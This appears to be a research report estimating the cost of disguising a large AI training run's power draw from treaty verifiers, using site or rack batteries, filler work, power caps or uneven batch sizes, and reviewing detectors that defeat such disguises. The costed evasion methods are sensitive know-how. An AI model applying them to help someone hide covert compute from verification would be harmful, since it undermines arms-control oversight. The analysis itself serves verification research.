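The example run's largest drop in power draw is 80 MW, from 100 MW to 20 MW at idle. Covering that drop for one minute takes 1.3 MWh of storage, which would cost only $156,000 at $117 per kWh. But no such battery is for sale, because no lithium iron phosphate cell can charge fully in a minute.

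Grid batteries are designed to discharge even more slowly. Their owners mostly earn money by storing electricity for a few hours, so manufacturers sell systems that last two or four hours. A buyer who needs 80 MW from a two-hour system gets 160 MWh, even if they need less. That is 120 times the energy of the one-minute pause and about 90,000 times the 1.75 kWh that the one-second rhythm needs.

A two-hour battery can therefore smooth hour-long swings in power draw as well as minute-long ones, at the same price. If the operator keeps it about half full, it can absorb 80 MW for an hour during a pause or supply 80 MW for an hour afterward.

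| What the battery covers | Energy needed | Two-hour battery to buy | Price at $117 per kWh | Price at $250 per kWh | Share of server cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second rhythm only | 1.75 kWh | 21 MW, 42 MWh | $4.9 million | $10.5 million | 0.2–0.4% |
| Largest drop for one minute | 1.3 MWh | 80 MW, 160 MWh | $19 million | $40 million | 0.6–1.3% |
| Largest drop for one hour | 80 MWh | 80 MW, 160 MWh | $19 million | $40 million | 0.6–1.3% |

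The last column compares the price with the $3 billion cost of the computing hardware used in the example run. Even at the top of Lazard's range, the larger battery would cost $64 million, or 2.1 percent of that.

A custom battery that stored less energy would save little. The electronics to convert 80 MW would cost $12 million to $20 million without any cells, at the $150 to $250 per kW used for rack storage. The complete two-hour system costs $19 million at the world average price.

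### Running costs over 90 days

A site battery loses some of the energy that passes through it. The one-second rhythm would send 13.6 GWh through the battery over the run. If the battery returned 85 percent of that, slightly less than rack storage because the power also passes through a transformer, it would lose 2.0 GWh, worth about $200,000. The restarts would add 12 GWh of charging and another $170,000 in losses, compared with $1.3 million for holding the power up with filler.

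The batteries also need cooling. The larger system would have about 41 Megapacks. If each used an average of 10 kW for cooling, which is an assumed figure, the electricity would cost about $85,000.

The battery would wear only modestly because it is so large. The rhythm and the restarts together would put it through the equivalent of 160 full cycles, or 4 percent of its life if the cells last 4,000. BloombergNEF puts the average price of the battery packs alone at $70 per kWh, according to ESS News' *BNEF*. At that price, new packs for the whole system would cost about $11 million, and one run would use up about $450,000 of their value.

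The $40 million battery costs $2.4 million for 90 days at the 24 percent annual rate used for servers, which already allows for wear. Losses and cooling bring the total to about $2.8 million. Filler that covered both the dips and the restarts would cost $3.2 million in electricity, and $9 million or more if it also slowed training by 3 percent.

The 24 percent rate is probably too high, since grid batteries can last 15 years or more. If the purchase price were spread over 15 years at 6 percent interest, the battery would cost about $1 million for the run. But a cheater who abandoned the site after one run would lose most of the $40 million purchase price, which is about a fifth of the cost of the run.

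### The billion-dollar estimate

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that a battery suitable for a gigawatt data center would cost "close to a billion dollars". In line with that estimate, xAI has since spent $1.03 billion on batteries for sites that, according to SpaceX, have about one gigawatt of computing power. Multiplying Lazard's prices by ten gives $380 million to $800 million for two hours of storage and $760 million to $1.57 billion for four.

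Smoothing accounts for only a small part of that sum. Ten copies of the example run would swing by 300 MW, and a two-hour battery that absorbed the swing would cost about $105 million at $250 per kWh. Also covering every copy falling to idle at once would raise the cost to $400 million. The rest of the billion pays for longer backup and demand response, which is why SemiAnalysis based its estimate on batteries that last several hours.

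At the smaller figure of $105 million, the battery would pay for itself in roughly 18 months compared with dummy work, even if the dummy work never slowed the training. The battery would lose about $8 million of electricity a year, while dummy work would use $76 million a year on ten example runs. An operator with a gigawatt site and several years of training ahead would have little reason to prefer dummy work.

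### How much an honest operator would buy anyway

xAI bought batteries for Colossus even though it had no treaty to evade, and its purchases come to about $1 million per megawatt of computing power. A 100 MW site equipped on the same scale would already have $100 million worth of batteries, two and a half times what the example run needs to cover its largest drop in power draw for an hour.

A cheater who already owned such a site would pay only for using the batteries harder, about $450,000 in energy losses and cooling and another $450,000 in wear. Together these are less than half a percent of the cost of the run.

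Using the same batteries for backup would conflict with hiding a pause, because backup requires a full battery and hiding a pause requires an empty one. SemiAnalysis describes a similar conflict between backup and demand response. But at $250 per kWh, $100 million buys 400 MWh, so the operator could leave 80 MWh empty and still have enough charge to run the site at full power for more than three hours.

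Some honest operators don't buy batteries on this scale. Meta smooths its GB200 cluster with software, and many data centers have only a few minutes of battery power to cover the time until diesel generators start. At a site like that, the whole $40 million would be an extra cost of hiding.

Scarce grid connections are a reason to expect more sites with batteries, like Colossus. The example run's servers cost about $2 million a day whether or not they have power. If installing a $40 million battery led a utility to connect the site 20 days sooner, the battery would pay for itself before any training run began. Demand response payments matter much less. SemiAnalysis expects five-figure credits on the electricity bill, which it calls "at best a rounding error".

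## The cost of changing the training schedule instead

Batteries, filler and power floors change the power that reaches the meter but leave the training schedule regular. A cheater can also change the schedule so that iterations no longer repeat at a steady rate. This takes no new equipment, but it can leave the GPUs idle or make the model learn less from its data. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such disguises against a verifier with a facility meter and measured their cost. They concluded that a modest meter makes hidden training "both detectable and expensive".

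### The simulated site and its detector

Kimpson and colleagues simulated power readings because they had no recordings from a real site. In each simulation, one large job takes 90 percent of the site's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt finished models to new uses, share the rest. In half of the simulations the large job is a forbidden training run, and in the other half it is the inference that the operator declared. The detector has to distinguish the two cases using five minutes of meter readings.

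The training run follows Ko and Zhu's model, except that its cadence drifts, as real cadences do because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run for seconds to hours. Ko and Zhu gave no model of inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built one from the way serving software schedules requests. In their model, inference power fluctuates more than training power at the relevant frequencies, but without a regular cadence.

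A steady cadence produces a spike at one frequency, which the usual test is designed to detect. Drift in the cadence spreads the spike over neighboring frequencies. The test detected 98 percent of the simulated runs when the cadence held steady, 59 percent when it drifted slightly, and 23 percent when it drifted more.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a tone whose frequency drifts. The method cuts the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical strength in that piece. It then looks for the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump between frequencies. A path can follow a real cadence with little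 penalty because the cadence changes slowly, but a path that follows random noise loses most of what it gains because the noise peaks at a different frequency in each piece.

The tracker raises an alarm when the best path scores higher than 99 percent of the inference recordings. At that 1 percent false-alarm rate, it caught every undisguised training run at moderate drift and 96 percent at the largest drift.

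Two readings a second are enough for the tracker, as long as the meter averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent with one reading a second. It fell to 32 percent when each reading was averaged over a full second, because that average covers a whole cycle of a typical run and the high and low phases cancel.

### Disguises that leave the GPUs idle

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed a cheater who knows the detector, its alarm threshold and the meter. They tested eight kinds of disguise on the large training run, across 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker caught at least 95 percent of the runs. For four of the disguises, they also measured how much extra time a single A100 needed per unit of training data.

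| Change to the schedule | Five-minute recordings that escaped | Extra machine time or compute | Length of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random idle time between iterations | 24% | 159% | 233 days |
| Idle time that makes the cadence drift | 3% at most | 356% | 410 days |
| Uneven work per iteration, larger batches on average | 55% | 267% | about 264 days |
| Uneven work per iteration, same average batch | 73% | 93%, or 81% after tuning | 174 days, or 163 |

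Adding idle time hides a run poorly because the tracker can follow a cadence that shifts. The 143 extra days in the first row would cost about $280 million in servers alone, more than the undisguised run. Adding still more idle time hid fewer recordings, and only 12 percent escaped detection at a machine-time overhead of 375 percent.

None of the other disguises hid a run from the tracker. These included moving the cadence within the searched range, softening the jumps between high and low power, mixing the run with other jobs, and filling the power dips, which failed at every level of filling that Kimpson and colleagues tried. The tracker measures how far a beat stands out from the fluctuations around it, so a shallower beat in an otherwise quiet signal can still score highly. This suggests that relying on the GB200's power floor may not hide a run, since the floor would leave a third of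 the example run's swing in place.

### Why uneven batches learn less

The remaining disguise varies the amount of work in each iteration. A GPU usually processes several small portions of data, called micro-batches, before each update to the model's parameters. Varying the number of micro-batches irregularly changes the length of the compute phase, so the power draw loses its regular rhythm. The GPUs never wait, and training speed on the A100 didn't change.

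The cost appears in the learning. Each update relies on an estimate of the gradient, and the estimate is noisy because it comes from a sample of the data. A larger batch gives a better estimate, but only up to a point. Once the estimate is nearly exact, more data adds almost nothing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe this with a simple formula. An update on a batch of size *B* makes a fraction

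*B* / (*B* + *N*)

of the progress that a perfect gradient would allow. *N* is the gradient noise scale, roughly the batch size at which the noise in the estimate is as large as the gradient itself. Far below *N*, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress. Far above it, doubling the batch mostly wastes computation.

Uneven batch sizes increase the amount of data a run needs. In a made-up example with a noise scale of 14 micro-batches, the value Kimpson and colleagues measured in their test, an update on 8 micro-batches makes 8/22, or 36 percent, of the maximum progress. If the updates instead alternate between 2 and 14 micro-batches, which uses the same amount of data, they make 2/16 and 14/28 of the maximum, or 31 percent on average. The larger batches don't gain enough to make up for the progress lost on the smaller ones, so the run needs about 16 percent more data to get as far.

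To measure the real loss of efficiency, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens (fragments of words) of educational web text, using one A100. They ran each schedule three times. The honest and disguised runs used the same micro-batches in the same order and differed only in how many went into each update. They then compared how much data each schedule needed to reach the same loss, the measure of prediction error.

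The version with larger batches on average needed 267 ± 33 percent more data than an honest run, which would have reached the same loss with about 109 million tokens instead of 400 million. The version that kept the average batch size unchanged needed 93 percent more data, or 81 percent more after Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for the honest and disguised runs.

The form that slowed training less also hid more recordings, so a cheater would have no reason to use the slower one. The slower form's 267 percent figure therefore matters little, and it overstates the time a large cluster would need. That form updates the model about a third as often for the same data, so the GPUs would also stop to communicate a third as often. On the example run, this would shorten training from 330 days to about 264. The A100 test couldn't show this saving because it used a single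 GPU, which doesn't have to stop to communicate with others.

Needing 93 percent more compute, the example run would take 174 days instead of 90. The extra 84 days would cost about $183 million in servers and electricity, nearly doubling the price of the run. A cheater who had to finish in 90 days would need about 51,000 more GB200s, with computing hardware worth about $2.8 billion. A cheater who kept the same cluster and deadline would get a model that an honest run could produce in 47 days.

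### Would a large run pay the same price?

The learning test used a tiny model, and Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether the cost holds at frontier scale. One reason for doubt is that their formula underestimates the costs they measured. It predicted 163 percent for the form with larger batches, but they measured 267 percent. Applied to the cheaper form, it gives about 25 percent, compared with a measured 93 percent.

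The formula assumes that every update uses the ideal step size for its batch, but the test runs didn't. When Kimpson and colleagues scaled the step size with the batch in one common way, the cost rose to 116 percent. The measured cost may therefore come partly from the difficulty of tuning an uneven run, and a better recipe could reduce it. They also tried only a few schedules, so 81 percent is an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest disguise of this kind. If a cheater got the cost down to 25 percent, the example run would take about 112 days and cost an extra $49 million.

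The extra data needed also depends on the ratio of the batch size to the noise scale. If the noise scale in the made-up example were ten times larger, alternating between 2 and 14 micro-batches would take 3 percent more data instead of 16. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale grows as the loss falls during training. According to *OpenGNS* (2026), it is about the same for models of different sizes at the same loss. A frontier model reaches a much lower loss than a 30-million-parameter one, so its noise scale should be larger, which lowers the ratio. But it also trains with larger batches, because tens of thousands of GPUs each need a share of the data, and this raises the ratio.

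Measurements of the critical batch size, the largest batch that doesn't waste much data, don't make the prediction easier. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly by training with different batch sizes and found the same trend in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which summarizes their results, the critical batch size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off. A common simplified estimate of the noise scale can be orders of magnitude smaller than the critical batch size. Large batches are most wasteful in the early stage, which takes up much of a short test, and may do less harm later, when most of a 90-day run takes place.

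Changing the batch size doesn't in itself make training worse. Merrill and colleagues started with a small batch and enlarged it as the critical batch size grew, and their 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss with 43 percent fewer updates. But that change is gradual, so a tracker that tolerates drift could follow it. Hiding the run requires batch sizes that differ sharply from one iteration to the next, and nobody seems to have measured how much that would add to the cost of training a large model.

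### What a day of readings adds

A five-minute recording is a small part of a 90-day run, so the verifier can combine many of them. Kimpson and colleagues compared each recording's score with the scores of 5,000 inference recordings and converted it into a number that averages at most 1 if the site is honest. They multiplied these numbers together through the day and raised an alarm if the product passed 1,000. An honest site has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, close to the intended rate.

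Within six hours, the test flagged every run that used the form with larger batches. It flagged 44 percent of the runs with the cheaper form within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. For 25 of the 26 runs it missed, the evidence didn't grow on average, so this test would not catch them even if it ran for months.

Kimpson and colleagues got the 87 percent figure by drawing each run's cadence at random, which favors the verifier. The runs that escaped detection had cadences in one part of the range, so a cheater who knew how the detector worked might be able to choose a cadence there and escape more than 13 percent of the time.

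The verifier can improve its methods too. Kimpson and colleagues tested a statistic that adds up the evidence from all possible paths instead of only the best one. This raised the detection rate in a single recording from 28 to 36 percent against the cheaper form, and from 45 to 61 percent against the other. The cheater must choose a disguise before the run, but the verifier can store the readings and reanalyze them years later with a better method.

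### Probes on single GPUs

A verifier with access inside a site could measure the power draw of individual GPUs instead of the whole site. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their classifier needed five seconds of readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before.

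They then disguised fine-tuning as inference in four ways on 17 models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and published the loss of speed for four of them, measured as the drop in real training tokens per second compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues cite the range of 28 to 69 percent beside their own figures, but theirs are increases in machine time, so the two aren't directly comparable. A 69 percent loss of throughput more than triples the machine time, while the 159 percent increase from random idle time is a 61 percent loss of throughput. The table converts the losses for the four disguises to machine time.

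| Disguise | Throughput lost | Extra machine time | Length of the example run | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the parameter update | 28–56% | 39–126% | 125–204 days | 100% |
| Throttling the GPU | 39–42% | 64–72% | 148–154 days | 100% |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 48–56% | 93–128% | 173–206 days | 99–100% |
| Partial training mixed with inference | 34–69% | 51–226% | 136–293 days | 48–88% |

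The detection rates are for a classifier trained on the other three disguises but not on the one it was tested on. For the last row, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during a parameter update, and detection rose to at least 98 percent.

That last disguise uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves most of the model's parameters fixed. It suits a cheater who wants to adapt an existing model, but it is much less useful for training a new frontier model from scratch, which is the kind of forbidden run the example represents. The throughput figures for LoRA also leave out any loss in how well the model learns when only the add-on is trained.

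Each of the four costs is for one attempt at a disguise, not for successfully hiding a run. The detector caught most of these attempts. The costs also come from a single GPU, so they don't include any effect on communication between GPUs.

### Checking against what the operator declared

Both detectors described so far look for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a way to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. The verifier first records the operator's own GPU in each declared state, which in this study were a language model generating text, the same model reading prompts, and an idle chip. Software learns what those recordings look like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of training or of disguises.

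On one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows of disguised training. The disguises included padded or irregular iterations, a power cap, and sharing the GPU with inference. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training inside declared inference, the monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle.

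This makes cheating harder, because the power draw has to look like the declared inference. Filler would probably make the cheating easier to detect. The monitor's alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time while the GPU did undeclared non-AI work, which included the kind of matrix multiplication that filler programs perform.

Kimpson didn't measure what it would cost to beat the check, and he didn't adapt his disguises to it. The model had only 168 million parameters, whereas a real inference service runs many large models under changing load, and the verifier would have to record every kind of work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. The alarms reveal that kind of omission, but if the operator secretly trains while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Kimpson advises verifiers to supervise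 the recordings and to test the monitor with their own training runs.

### The battery that the simulations leave out

The conclusion that hiding is expensive depends on the options the simulations gave the cheater, which didn't include a large battery. Kimpson and colleagues assume that power reaches the meter unchanged, or at most through a simple filter. They list as a limitation that a store large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase any passive signature, but they don't estimate its price. Rack batteries would nearly flatten the example run's power draw for $2.4 million or less, about the same as a learning cost of 1.2 percent. Even if a better recipe cut the learning cost to 25 percent, uneven batches would cost some 20 times as much as the batteries, so a cheater who can install storage has no reason to change the training schedule.

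The closest equivalent to a battery in the simulations is a filter that weakens power swings around one frequency. Removing half of the swing lowered detection by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90 to 100 percent near the middle of the cadence range cut detection to between 45 and 63 percent. Nobody has tested the tracker on a load that a battery smooths at every frequency, as Jensen and colleagues' EasyRider would.

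The tracker might do better than the size of the reduction suggests. It compares the beat with the fluctuations around it, so shrinking both together changes its score little until they are smaller than the meter's own noise. In the simulations, the irregular fluctuations of a training run were about 30 times as large as that noise. EasyRider's reduction of about 98 percent would shrink them fiftyfold, to just below the noise, but the beat is much larger than the fluctuations and could still be visible. A cheater would therefore be safer with a slower filter, though the noise level is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

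The verifier's best answer is to move the meter. Besides the cable between a site battery and the halls, it could go on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the cadence of the run. For batteries inside the racks, the meter has to go inside too, close to where Gargiulo and Kulp put their probe. Without such access, the verifier would be left with the total energy, which limits hidden computation only weakly, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

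Rahman and Tajdari (2026) also argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that disguises are uneconomic at frontier scale, but they do not estimate what the disguises would cost.

### How far to trust simulated power

Kimpson and colleagues haven't checked the inference half of the simulation against recordings of real services, so it has less support than the half taken from Ko and Zhu. The alarm threshold depends on the inference half, which they modeled as a single serving system. At a real site, thousands of servers would answer separate requests, so the total power draw would be steadier. The small training runs that an agreement allows could then stand out more clearly, and the verifier might have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms.

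Some harmless loads also draw power in a regular cycle. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues ran three classifiers on five loads that looked like training but weren't, including inference with requests arriving at regular intervals and the cycling of a power controller. The classifiers labeled at least 97 percent of the recordings as training. Large batches of offline inference might have the same effect. An operator whose power readings looked like training could therefore offer an innocent explanation, which an inspector would have to check by other means.

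The simulations tested each disguise only on its own. A cheater could combine a small battery with mildly uneven batches. The beat in the power draw would then be fainter and less regular, so it should be harder to follow than with either disguise alone. It isn't known how often this combination would be detected or how much it would impair learning. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the simulated power traces by recording real training on many GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the hardware.

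## Total cost of a frontier-scale run and what an observer could notice

Flattening the example run's power draw can cost from less than half a million dollars to almost as much as the run itself, depending on the method. The undisguised run costs about $196 million in server time and electricity. The table counts equipment at 24 percent of its price per year, which assumes that the cheater keeps using it.

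| Method | Extra energy | Extra time | Equipment to buy | Cost for the run | Share of the run's cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 power floor | 13 GWh (7%) | not published | none | $1.2 million | 0.6% | estimate; Microsoft simulated a similar case |
| Filler, no slowdown | 19 GWh (10%) | none | none | $1.9 million | 1.0% | estimate |
| Filler, 3% slowdown | 26 GWh (13%) | 2.8 days | none | $8.0 million | 4.1% | slowdown reported by Meta as an upper limit |
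| Filler, 5% slowdown | 31 GWh (16%) | 4.7 days | none | $12.3 million | 6.3% | slowdown reported by Microsoft as an upper limit |
| Power cap across the whole swing | 11% less to 5% more | 14–33 days | none | $25–67 million | 13–34% | slowdown measured on four GPUs at a time |
| Rack batteries, prototype's price | 3 GWh (2%) | none | $35 million | $2.4 million | 1.2% | 10 kW prototype measured, cluster estimated |
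| Rack batteries, component prices | 1 GWh (1%) | none | $3.5–5.8 million | $0.3–0.5 million | 0.2% | estimate |
| Site battery | 5 GWh (2%) | none | $40 million | $2.8 million | 1.4% | estimate from xAI's purchases |
| Floor and rack batteries | 13–16 GWh (7–8%) | not published | $1.2–35 million | $1.4–3.6 million | 0.7–1.8% | estimate |
| Filler and site battery | 22–29 GWh (11–15%) | 0–2.8 days | $40 million | $4.5–10.7 million | 2.3–5.4% | estimate |
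| Uneven batches | 183 GWh (93%) | 84 days | none | $183 million | 93% | measured on a 30-million-parameter model |

Methods that only waste electricity or tie up equipment add less than 2 percent to the cost of the run. Methods that slow training cost several times more, and uneven batches nearly double the run's total. None of these figures comes from measurements on a cluster as large as the example run's. The evidence is strongest for filler, which Ardestani and colleagues showed working on a large training cluster at Meta, and weakest for rack batteries at component prices, which nobody appears to have built.

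The methods also differ in how much they hide. The power floor leaves a 10 MW step in every cycle. Rack batteries leave a faint ripple and don't cover pauses. Only the two rows with a site battery include the cost of hiding 22 restarts a day. Filler could also hide the restarts, for another $1.3 million in electricity.

### Two combinations

Setting the power floor to its highest level cuts the energy that rack batteries must store in each cycle from 6.3 to 2.1 megajoules. At component prices, the batteries then cost $1.2 million to $1.9 million instead of $3.5 million to $5.8 million. But the floor uses $1.2 million of electricity during the run, far more than it saves on batteries. At the prototype's price, the floor saves nothing on equipment, because each unit carries the rack's entire power however large the swing is.

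The floor is more useful when the storage is too small to flatten the power draw by itself. The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 power supplies store a little over half the energy the example run needs without the floor, but more than the 2.1 megajoules it needs with the floor. An operator who already had those supplies would pay for the floor's electricity and for wear on the GPU's smoothing circuit.

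Filler can cover the one-second dips while a site battery covers restarts. This avoids the battery's energy losses on the one-second dips and the cost of running filler through restarts. Using both still costs $4.5 million, compared with $3.2 million for filler alone and $2.8 million for the battery alone. The extra money makes the power trace flatter, because filler can respond within milliseconds while a site battery may take longer to detect a change.

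### Scaling up to a gigawatt

A one-gigawatt run of the same shape would cost about $2 billion. Most of the costs in the table would grow tenfold, though the price of servers and buildings might grow a little less. Epoch AI notes that scaling its data center model from 100 MW to 1 GW is "not totally linear". Its estimate of the yearly cost per megawatt fell from $10.8 million to $8.5 million, but Epoch AI also replaced H100 servers with GB200s and updated other prices, so the effect of size alone is unclear.

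The cost of hiding interruptions grows much faster than the site, because ten times as many GPUs fail ten times as often and each failure idles ten times as much power. At the interruption rate used for the table, a gigawatt of H100s would have 220 interruptions a day, or one every six and a half minutes. Holding the power up through all of them would cost about $130 million, compared with $1.3 million for a site a tenth the size, and the job would be idle more than three-quarters of the time. An operator would have to split the job into groups of GPUs that can keep running when another group fails, as Meta does, which would also make interruptions much cheaper to hide.

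Filler can also slow a job more as the job grows, because there are more GPUs that can hold up the rest. If each GPU had a one-in-a-million chance per iteration of stopping its filler late, late stops would delay about 5 percent of iterations on the example run and 42 percent on a gigawatt run.

Larger runs are easier for a verifier to detect. With ten times as many GPUs, the synchronized power swings are ten times as large, but fluctuations that are independent from one GPU to the next are only about three times as large. Kimpson and colleagues found that the A100's own power controller cycles about once every two or three seconds. They expect these cycles to mostly cancel across thousands of cards, which would make the rhythm of training stand out more.

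Some grid limits don't grow with the site. Denmark's limit of 60 MW per minute is 60 percent of the example run's peak per minute, but only 6 percent of a gigawatt run's. An honest operator of a gigawatt site would therefore have to smooth its power draw more, so hiding a run there would take less additional smoothing.

### What real runs cost

The example run is about the size of a real frontier run. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest run to date at over 100 MW as of August 2026, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Both charts use Epoch AI's model database, so they don't independently check its estimates.

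Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. The number of GPU-hours is uncertain because it rests on vague public statements by xAI. Multiplying the GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per GPU-hour gave the same total cost as adding a share of the hardware's purchase price to the electricity bill.

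| | Example run | Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 164 million | 246 million |
| Electricity | 197 GWh | 310 GWh |
| Total cost | $196 million | $490 million |
| Cost per H100-hour | $1.20 | $1.99 |
| Electricity's share of the cost | 10% | 5–13% |

The Grok 4 figure for electricity includes cooling, and its cost per GPU-hour is higher partly because a rental price also covers buildings, staff and the owner's profit. At $1.99 per GPU-hour, the example run would cost about $327 million, and filler without a slowdown would make up 0.6 percent of the cost instead of 1.0 percent. A 3 percent slowdown would still add about 3 percent, because the cost of lost time rises in proportion to the total. Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt site, which also includes buildings and staff, gives about $210 million for 100 MW over 90 days, which is between the example run's original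 cost and $327 million.

Electricity's share of Grok 4's cost is a range because Epoch AI assumed prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wasting another 10 percent of the run's electricity would add $2.5 million to $6.2 million, or about 1 percent of the total cost.

Electricity is an even smaller share of the cost of developing a model as a whole. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts it at 2 to 6 percent once staff and experiments are included, compared with 47 to 64 percent for computing hardware and 29 to 49 percent for staff. These figures cover older models, but newer evidence from Epoch AI also suggests that the final run is a small part of the expense. It accounts for less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. If an agreement forbids only large runs, the final run may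 be all that a cheater has to hide. If hiding it adds 4 percent to the cost of the run, that would add less than 1 percent to the computing budget.

### What a cheater pays beyond an honest operator

An honest operator training at the same scale would already pay for some smoothing, so the extra cost of hiding the run depends on how much smoothing the site has done for its utility.

| What the site already does | What that costs an honest operator | What a cheater adds |
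|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | nothing | the full cost in the first table |
| Fills dips to keep the swing within 10 MW | $1.2 million of electricity, plus any slowdown | $0.6 million to fill the rest and $1.3 million to cover restarts |
| Owns batteries on xAI's scale | about $100 million of batteries | $0.9 million in losses, cooling and wear |

More sites will probably move into the last two rows. Mughees and colleagues report that the utility Dominion Energy traced an oscillation of about 15 cycles a second in Northern Virginia to a single data center campus. They also report that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert because of repeated disconnections of more than 1,000 MW of computing load. Both problems give utilities a reason to ask for better control of data center power, though neither is the one-second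 rhythm of training.

Suppliers and researchers are working on ways to smooth power draw. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information* describes the settings for the GPU's smoothing feature in the ordinary documentation for its management software. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* describes combining storage hardware with software control as an industry direction. According to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), on-site batteries are a promising way to smooth training loads, but designing good controls for them is still an open problem.

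The extra cost is most clearly small at a site that has openly trained models before. A cheater who declares the site an inference service can't use synchronous training to explain why it smooths its power draw. Some of the equipment still needs no explanation, because the power supplies in GB300 racks include capacitors whatever the racks run, and site batteries also provide backup.

### Who would find the cost too high

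No study of hidden training appears to set a cost above which an operator would give up. That limit depends on which resources are scarce for the operator.

Money is unlikely to stop a large company in a race from hiding a run. SpaceX's $15.8 billion of capital spending on AI in the second quarter of 2026 would pay for about 80 example runs. Time matters more. A three-day delay might be acceptable, but the 84 extra days that uneven batches need could let a competitor release a better model first. A smaller company might find it hard to raise the $40 million for a site battery, since that is a fifth of the cost of the run and is due before training starts.

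Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state, which would care even less about a few million dollars. But such a state might be short of chips, especially under export controls. Making up for a 3 percent slowdown would take about 1,700 more GB200s, and making up for uneven batches would take about 51,000. Batteries require no extra chips, so a shortage would push a state toward them.

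Extra chip time can also expose a cheater. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. If a disguise makes training take longer, the data center has to account for the extra chip time in the register.

### Extra energy and heat

Filling every dip in the example run takes 9 MW, which ends up as heat that the cooling system has to remove. The utility would see the electricity on its billing meter, a verifier would see it on the facility meter, and an inspector might measure the heat inside the building. But a busier site also uses more power, so the extra energy is suspicious only if the verifier knows how much the site should use.

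Cooling and other overheads make that harder to know. Mughees and colleagues estimate that these overheads account for 9 to 17 percent of a facility's energy, and cooling demand changes with the weather. The operator's own instruments may not settle the question either. Ardestani and colleagues found that power readings from Meta's racks were consistently higher than those from an oscilloscope, so the operator's figures can differ from an outside meter's without any deception.

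In a separate paper on total energy, Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. A site's energy use *E* has three parts:

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

*C*₁ is the number of operations in the declared work, *C*₂ is the number in the hidden work, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the energy per operation for each, and *E*₀ is overhead such as idle power. The verifier sees only *E*, and has to accept any total that an honest operator could have reached. A cheater can therefore do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work. The most that fits within the energy limit is:

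*C*₂ = [(*r*₁ᵐᵃˣ − *r*₁ᵐⁱⁿ)*C*₁ + Δ*E*₀] / *r*₂

Here Δ*E*₀ is the range within which the overhead can vary. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues found that on NVIDIA A100s, the energy per operation of the declared work varied by a factor of two even when the verifier knew its number format, mainly because some data values take more energy to multiply than others. In the worst case, the verifier couldn't use meter readings to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the site's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler 8-bit format, which the A100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit format of the declared work. Real schedules may not reach this upper limit. When the team built schedules that matched an honest run's energy, they hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

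| What the verifier can rely on | Hidden work in any format | Hidden work known to be 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| A power meter and the declared number format | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| Also re-running the declared work, with the prover's clock speed known | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Also assuming that hidden work consists of realistic AI calculations | 0.071 | – |
| Also knowing that the GPUs are never cold and idle | 0.059 | – |

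The last column is the better guide for a hidden frontier run, because Kimpson and colleagues don't consider 8-bit pretraining a viable way to reach the capability a cheater would want. Re-running the declared work helps much less if the verifier can't observe the GPU's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. The limit would then stay near 1, and no tamper-proof method of observing the clock is ready for use. The lowest figure, 0.059, applies only if all the conditions in the table are met.

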